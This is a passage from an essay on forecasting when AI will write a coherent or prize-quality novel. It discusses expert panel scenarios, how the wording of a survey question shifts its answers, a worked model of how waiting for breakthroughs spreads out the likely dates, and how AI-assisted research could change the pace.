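The panel's forecast is the most relevant to plots, because each of its three scenarios for the end of 2030 includes a description of what AI can do with novels:

- In the slow scenario, AI writes respectable short stories, but its full-length novels need heavy rewriting by people to remove plot holes and keep the style consistent.
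- In the moderate scenario, AI drafts novels of 100,000 words that a mainstream publisher could release after the usual amount of editing.
- In the rapid scenario, a single AI agent writes a novel that would deserve a Pulitzer or a Booker Prize.

A coherent plot roughly separates the moderate scenario from the slow one, and the rapid scenario requires prize quality. On average, panelists answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

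In the first release of their report, Murphy and colleagues described the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. The panelists had instead been asked to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when the institute asks again in December 2030. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording, and now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the best fit.

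These two things can be very different. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to be impressed enough to choose the rapid scenario. She answers 25%. A second expert thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so spectacular that the whole panel will choose rapid, and that otherwise nobody will, so he also answers 25%. The first expert thinks the rapid scenario has almost no chance of winning the vote, while the second thinks it has a 25% chance. The answers alone don't show which view most of the panel holds.

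Even an accurate probability for the rapid scenario wouldn't be the probability of AI writing the novel, because the scenario covers much more. The agent also turns its book into a two-hour film, negotiates the contracts and runs the marketing. AI compresses years of research into months or less, no human freelance programmer can outperform it, and robots fix the plumbing in a stranger's house. Panelists choose whichever scenario fits best overall, so if AI wrote superb novels in 2030 but robots still struggled with plumbing, many might reasonably choose the moderate scenario.

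The institute also counts an ability only if AI has it cheaply and reliably. The cost can't exceed the pay of a suitable professional for the same amount of time, which is an easy condition to meet for novels, since some scaffolds already produce 100,000 words for less than two dollars. The reliability condition is harder to apply, because AI should generally be at least as reliable as people who do the job for a living, and hardly any professional novelist writes even one Pulitzer-quality book.

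### What can be judged already

None of the deadlines has passed yet. The bet covers the period to the end of 2027, the Metaculus question about a bestseller runs to the end of 2029, and the panel votes a year later. The oldest forecasts haven't been proved wrong, since AI could still take until the 2040s to write a bestseller, but they have lost most of their support. By 2023 the typical researcher had come to expect one sooner.

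The survey version of the milestone may already have been reached. A leading laboratory might well succeed if it spent the next year trying to produce one short story or formulaic novel as good as the weaker books on the list. Some books that rely heavily on AI already sell well, though nobody knows how much their human authors contributed. No laboratory has announced such an attempt, and the survey has no judges to decide whether one succeeded.

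On novels alone, the panel's slow scenario best matches what people have documented by October 2026. Novels written with the best scaffolds still contain many contradictions, and *The Ghost in the Machine* read like a draft. If the accusations against the disputed novels of 2026 are true, AI may already have produced text that major publishers were willing to buy, as in the moderate scenario. But a few successes out of an unknown number of attempts wouldn't show that AI can do this reliably.

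## Why the date of a research breakthrough is hard to forecast

A forecaster who thinks present methods are enough can estimate when AI will write a coherent novel by extending a trend. METR's time horizons, for example, would reach six-month tasks in 2028 or 2029, without allowing for fiction being harder than software. Someone who thinks such a novel depends on an idea nobody has had yet can't do this, because there is nothing to measure until someone has the idea.

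### Trends and discoveries

Forecasters can estimate how wrong a trend forecast may be by checking how well the trend predicted past results. For example, they can draw a line through METR's results up to 2023 and measure how far the 2024 results fell from it. They can't do this for a discovery, because it has no intermediate values to measure. Researchers could publish a hundred papers on planning long stories without solving the problem, and those papers might not show whether the solution was a month or thirty years away.

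Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review the methods people use to date AGI. They work for RAND, an American research institute, and had language models draft most of the text, which they then checked. They point out that extending a trend assumes that progress will continue as before, so the method can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. For example, they cite estimates that between 2026 and 2032 language models will have used up the good public text written by people, a limit that doesn't show up in the trend of past scores.

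Forecasters can also use the average time between past breakthroughs, but there have been too few to estimate it precisely. If three gaps between breakthroughs average ten years, and breakthroughs arrive at random, the 90% confidence interval for the true average is about 5 to 37 years. The estimate also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Including reinforcement learning for language models, rather than treating it as a continuation of earlier work, gives a shorter average.

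### Four unknowns

It isn't clear that a novel needs a breakthrough. Researchers disagree about whether even AGI needs one. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 people who had published AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought present methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% thought a breakthrough necessary for superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human experts. More researchers expect to need a breakthrough when the goal is harder, and a novel with a coherent plot is probably easier than AGI.

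If new research is needed, nobody knows how many breakthroughs it will take. The broadest argument for new research includes six unsolved problems, but writing fiction may require solving only one or two of them. The list could also be too short, since some problems show up only after researchers solve earlier ones.

No one knows how long each breakthrough will take, either. This is the hardest of the unknowns to estimate, for the same reasons that the historian fails.

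Finally, a result in a research paper has to become a working system. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an ability first exists inside a company from when it is used in products and when it affects society. They note that factories in the United States took two to four decades to get the main productivity gains from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Novel writing is near the fast end of this range because it requires no robots or regulatory approval, and the milestone needs only one working system at one laboratory. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 less than two years later. A lag of a year or two matters much less than the other three unknowns.

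### A worked example

An invented example shows how these unknowns combine. Suppose a coherent novel needs *n* breakthroughs, researchers pursue all of them at once, and each arrives at random after ten years on average. "At random" means that the chance of success in the next month is always the same, however long the search has lasted. The chance that one particular breakthrough has arrived within *t* years is then

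P(one by year t) = 1 − e^(−t/10)

The novel has to wait for the slowest one. If the searches are independent, the chance that all *n* have arrived is

P(all by year t) = (1 − e^(−t/10))^n

Setting this to one half gives the median wait:

t = −10 × ln(1 − 0.5^(1/n))

For three breakthroughs to have a 50% chance of all having arrived, each must have a chance of 0.5^(1/3), or about 79.4%, which takes 15.8 years to reach. The table also gives the 10th and 90th percentiles, the waits within which the novel has a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving.

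| Breakthroughs needed | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 16 years | 34 years |
| 6 | 11 years | 22 years | 41 years |

Even someone who knew that AI needed exactly three breakthroughs to write a coherent full-length novel, and knew how fast such breakthroughs come on average, would have to give a range of about 6 to 34 years to have an 80% chance of being right. More reading or better surveys wouldn't narrow that range, because this part of the uncertainty comes from luck.

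Now add doubt about whether the novel needs a breakthrough. Suppose there is a chance *w* that none is needed, in which case the novel arrives within two years, and otherwise it needs three. From the second year onward,

P(novel by year t) = w + (1 − w) × (1 − e^(−t/10))^3

If *w* is 40%, the median is about 8 years. It falls to 6 years at 45%, 3 at 49%, and less than 2 at 55%. The 90th percentile falls only slightly, from about 28 years at 40% to about 25 at 55%. Two forecasters who put *w* at 40% and 55% can therefore agree about almost everything else, including the long wait if new research is needed. But if they publish only their medians, the first will seem to expect the novel in the mid-2030s and the second almost immediately.

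The median of 8 years is also an odd summary of the first forecaster's view, because she expects the novel either very soon or much later. She gives only about a 10% chance to the period between the second and eighth years.

Her forecast will also have to change sharply if two years pass without a novel, because she can then rule out the possibility that no breakthrough was needed. Her median, by then six years away, will move to about fourteen years away. Someone who sees only the published dates might think she had lost her nerve, but she will have changed her forecast because she learned that a breakthrough is needed.

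The Cybernews poll gives some idea of how uncertain *w* is. If we count only the researchers who said present methods are enough, *w* is about 19% and the median is 13 years. If we also count those who said present methods might be enough, *w* rises to about 46% and the median falls to less than 6 years. How we count the undecided quarter of this small poll can therefore halve the median wait. These figures aren't forecasts for novels, because a share of respondents isn't a probability and the respondents were answering about AGI.

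The example leaves out a great deal:

- *The order of discoveries.* If each breakthrough depends on the one before, researchers can't pursue all three at once, and the median rises from 16 years to about 27.
- *Alternative routes.* If any one of the three would be enough, the median falls to a little over two years. Revision might make up for unreliable drafting in this way, for instance.
- *Shared causes.* One idea might solve several problems together, and a shortage of money or computing power could delay them all.
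- *Changes in effort.* Laboratories may put more people on a problem when it starts to look solvable, or when other problems run out.
- *Recognition.* A working method could sit unnoticed for a while, because few people will read enough machine-written novels to find out that the endings have improved.

### Asking for a year or for a chance

Forecasters might still know something useful about these unknowns, but their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, half the researchers named the years by which an event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the chance of the event by each of three given dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on their first survey, notes that the two versions are logically equivalent, since the answers to both are points on the same curve, but that people don't treat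 them as equivalent.

In the 2023 survey, researchers' forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people depended on how the question was worded. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. Researchers asked when this would be 50% likely gave a median of 20 years. Those asked how likely it was within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years, and their median reached 50% only for 40 years, twice as long as the first group's answer. Grace and colleagues also found a doubling after fitting curves to the answers, with the 50% date 17 years away under one wording and 34 under the other.

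The effect was just as strong in 2019. Zhang and colleagues found that asking researchers for years instead of chances shortened the expected wait by 57%. In an analysis that also included the researchers' backgrounds, only the question's wording significantly predicted their answers.

Nobody knows which version of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. They used both versions for every milestone, so the date of about 2030 for an AI-written bestseller is also an average of the two.

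Describing the same event in different words can matter even more. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. It persisted in the latest survey, run in December 2024, for which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. A survey that asked when AI could write a novel, and then when it could do a novelist's job, might also get dates decades apart.

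The most extreme example comes from forecasts of human extinction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as a 1-in-X chance and saw examples of other risks for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. People probably have firmer views about novels than about extinction, but the gap shows how little an exact number can mean when the event is unlike anything the forecaster has seen.

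Adamczewski recommends reporting two dates, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and never only the year with a 50% chance. Those figures are his own summary of the 2023 answers on tasks and occupations combined. He would also show how much the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. Their estimates of the chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2080 or 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. The forecaster in the worked example had a similar gap in her own beliefs.

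### What forecasters have got right

Sarma and colleagues rate the evidence people use to predict when AGI will arrive. They have a good deal of confidence in the growth of computing power, the amount companies are investing, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They have medium confidence that performance will keep improving predictably with scale, and low confidence in any specific date.

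One reason is that nobody has a track record of successfully forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions, in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. They also mention a tendency to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction is made. This may be bias, but if breakthroughs arrive at random, a sensible forecaster should also keep predicting the same wait until one arrives. It is therefore hard to tell from this pattern whether the forecasts are careless or well founded.

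More information hasn't made experts agree either. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. On the panel run by Murphy and colleagues, one quarter of the experts gave AI about an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

Individual forecasters also change their minds quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. A year later, his group, the AI Futures Project, published "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", an update listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The two dates may not refer to exactly the same event, but a forecast that moves three years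 later and then back isn't yet a reliable guide.

Forecasts of measured quantities have been much more accurate. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI, later compared their answers with what happened.

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
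|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

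These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change, except the ones for Cybench and revenue, which were too low. All of them concern quantities that somebody was already measuring, rather than when researchers would discover something.

The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks, because the final median forecast of 40% includes people who answered after scores had jumped. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and during that time OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model. The organizers' best estimate is that o3 scored 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. That score exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, only weeks after they made it.

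The arrival of o3 is a small example of why the timing of a breakthrough is hard to forecast, though whether it was a breakthrough depends on how one classifies reinforcement learning. Extrapolating the old trend would not have predicted the jump, but once it had happened, the rest of the year was fairly easy to forecast.

Accurate forecasts over one year also don't show whose long-range view is right. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what they mean, and no such score exists for novels.

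### When AI does some of the research

The worked example assumes research continues at a steady pace, but AI may change that pace. By OpenAI's figures, its agents have at least doubled their success rate on the company's research tasks since March. Sarma and colleagues note that in February the company called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model "instrumental in creating itself".

If AI doubled the speed of research immediately, the median wait for three breakthroughs would fall from 16 years to 8. If the doubling began after five years, the median wait would be a little over 10 years. In this example, a speedup could change the forecast more than any other factor except whether a breakthrough is needed at all.

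AI may speed up only part of the research. Suppose half of a project is programming and AI makes that half ten times faster. The whole project still takes 55% as long as before, which is less than a twofold speedup. In research on fiction, the slow part is often reading. AI could spend an afternoon writing the software for an experiment on whole novels, but people would still have to read the novels to judge their plots. Until models can judge plots reliably, AI can't do much to shorten this step.

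People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a controlled trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and newer ones may well save time. The programmers' misjudgment would still matter, because much of the evidence about AI's contribution to research comes from the staff of AI companies.

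Faster work doesn't guarantee faster progress. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if problems keep getting harder, help from AI may only maintain the present pace. Researchers in the 2023 survey also doubted that effort was the main limit. When asked to imagine the previous decade with each of five inputs halved in turn, they thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. If they are right, a shortage of computing power would soon limit what a large supply of AI researchers could do.

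A stronger objection is that present systems lack the abilities needed to invent their replacements. People would then have to make the decisive discovery themselves, and AI would mainly help test it. This would be a serious problem if the breakthrough required an entirely new idea, but much less of one if progress came from trying thousands of variations, which is how Branwen thinks researchers find algorithms.

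Researchers disagree about whether AI can already improve itself with little human help. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% said it can, while 35% thought this was between 3 and 25 years away. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast. Progress could stall for lack of computing power or become extremely fast, and he doesn't think anyone knows which will happen.

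Safety problems, by contrast, can slow development. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* quotes Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, who wrote in September 2026 that safety was becoming a more immediate limit on the development of leading models. By then Altman had told his staff he was open to slowing down, and Amodei had publicly called for it. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Later in September, the company paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

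Pauses like these don't change a forecast for novels much by themselves. If all the relevant research stopped for six months, every date in the example would come six months later, which is a small change compared with a range of 28 years. A lot of work could also continue during a pause in training the largest models, since scaffolds such as Wan and Chen's use models that already exist. A pause would matter more if the missing ability appeared only in much larger models, or if short pauses turned into a long agreement to slow down. Such an agreement would be a political decision, and trends in AI research are of very little use in predicting when governments or companies will make one.

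### Why not knowing doesn't mean a long wait

Some people who think new research is needed conclude from this uncertainty that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that beyond this nobody can tell whether it is 30 years away or 120. A similar argument about novels would be that the breakthrough is probably far off because nobody can date it.

Ruling out the next decade is reasonable if the number and speed of the breakthroughs are roughly known. If six breakthroughs are needed and each takes ten years on average, the chance that all of them arrive within ten years is only 6%, but it rises to 80% if the average is three years. People who confidently rule out the next decade are therefore claiming to know something about the speed of discovery, even though they also say nobody can know it.

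Uncertainty about the speed of research makes both early and late dates more likely. Suppose the novel needs three breakthroughs, and the average wait for each is known to be 10 years. The chance of a novel within five years is then 6%, and the chance that it takes more than 40 years is 5%. If that average is instead equally likely to be 3 years or 30, those chances rise to 27% and 30%, and the median becomes slightly earlier, at about 13 years instead of 16.

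In his AGI forecast, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He thinks AGI could come early if AI speeds up its own development, or late if computing power runs short around 2028 or models turn out to need a kind of memory that notes and other workarounds can't supply. He allows for dates after 2045 partly because he may be wrong about everything.

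The objection is right about averages, because a discovery can't arrive before today but there is no limit to how late it can be. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked how many years it would take until machines were 50% likely to be able to do every occupation gave a median answer of 70 years. The mean was about 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers.
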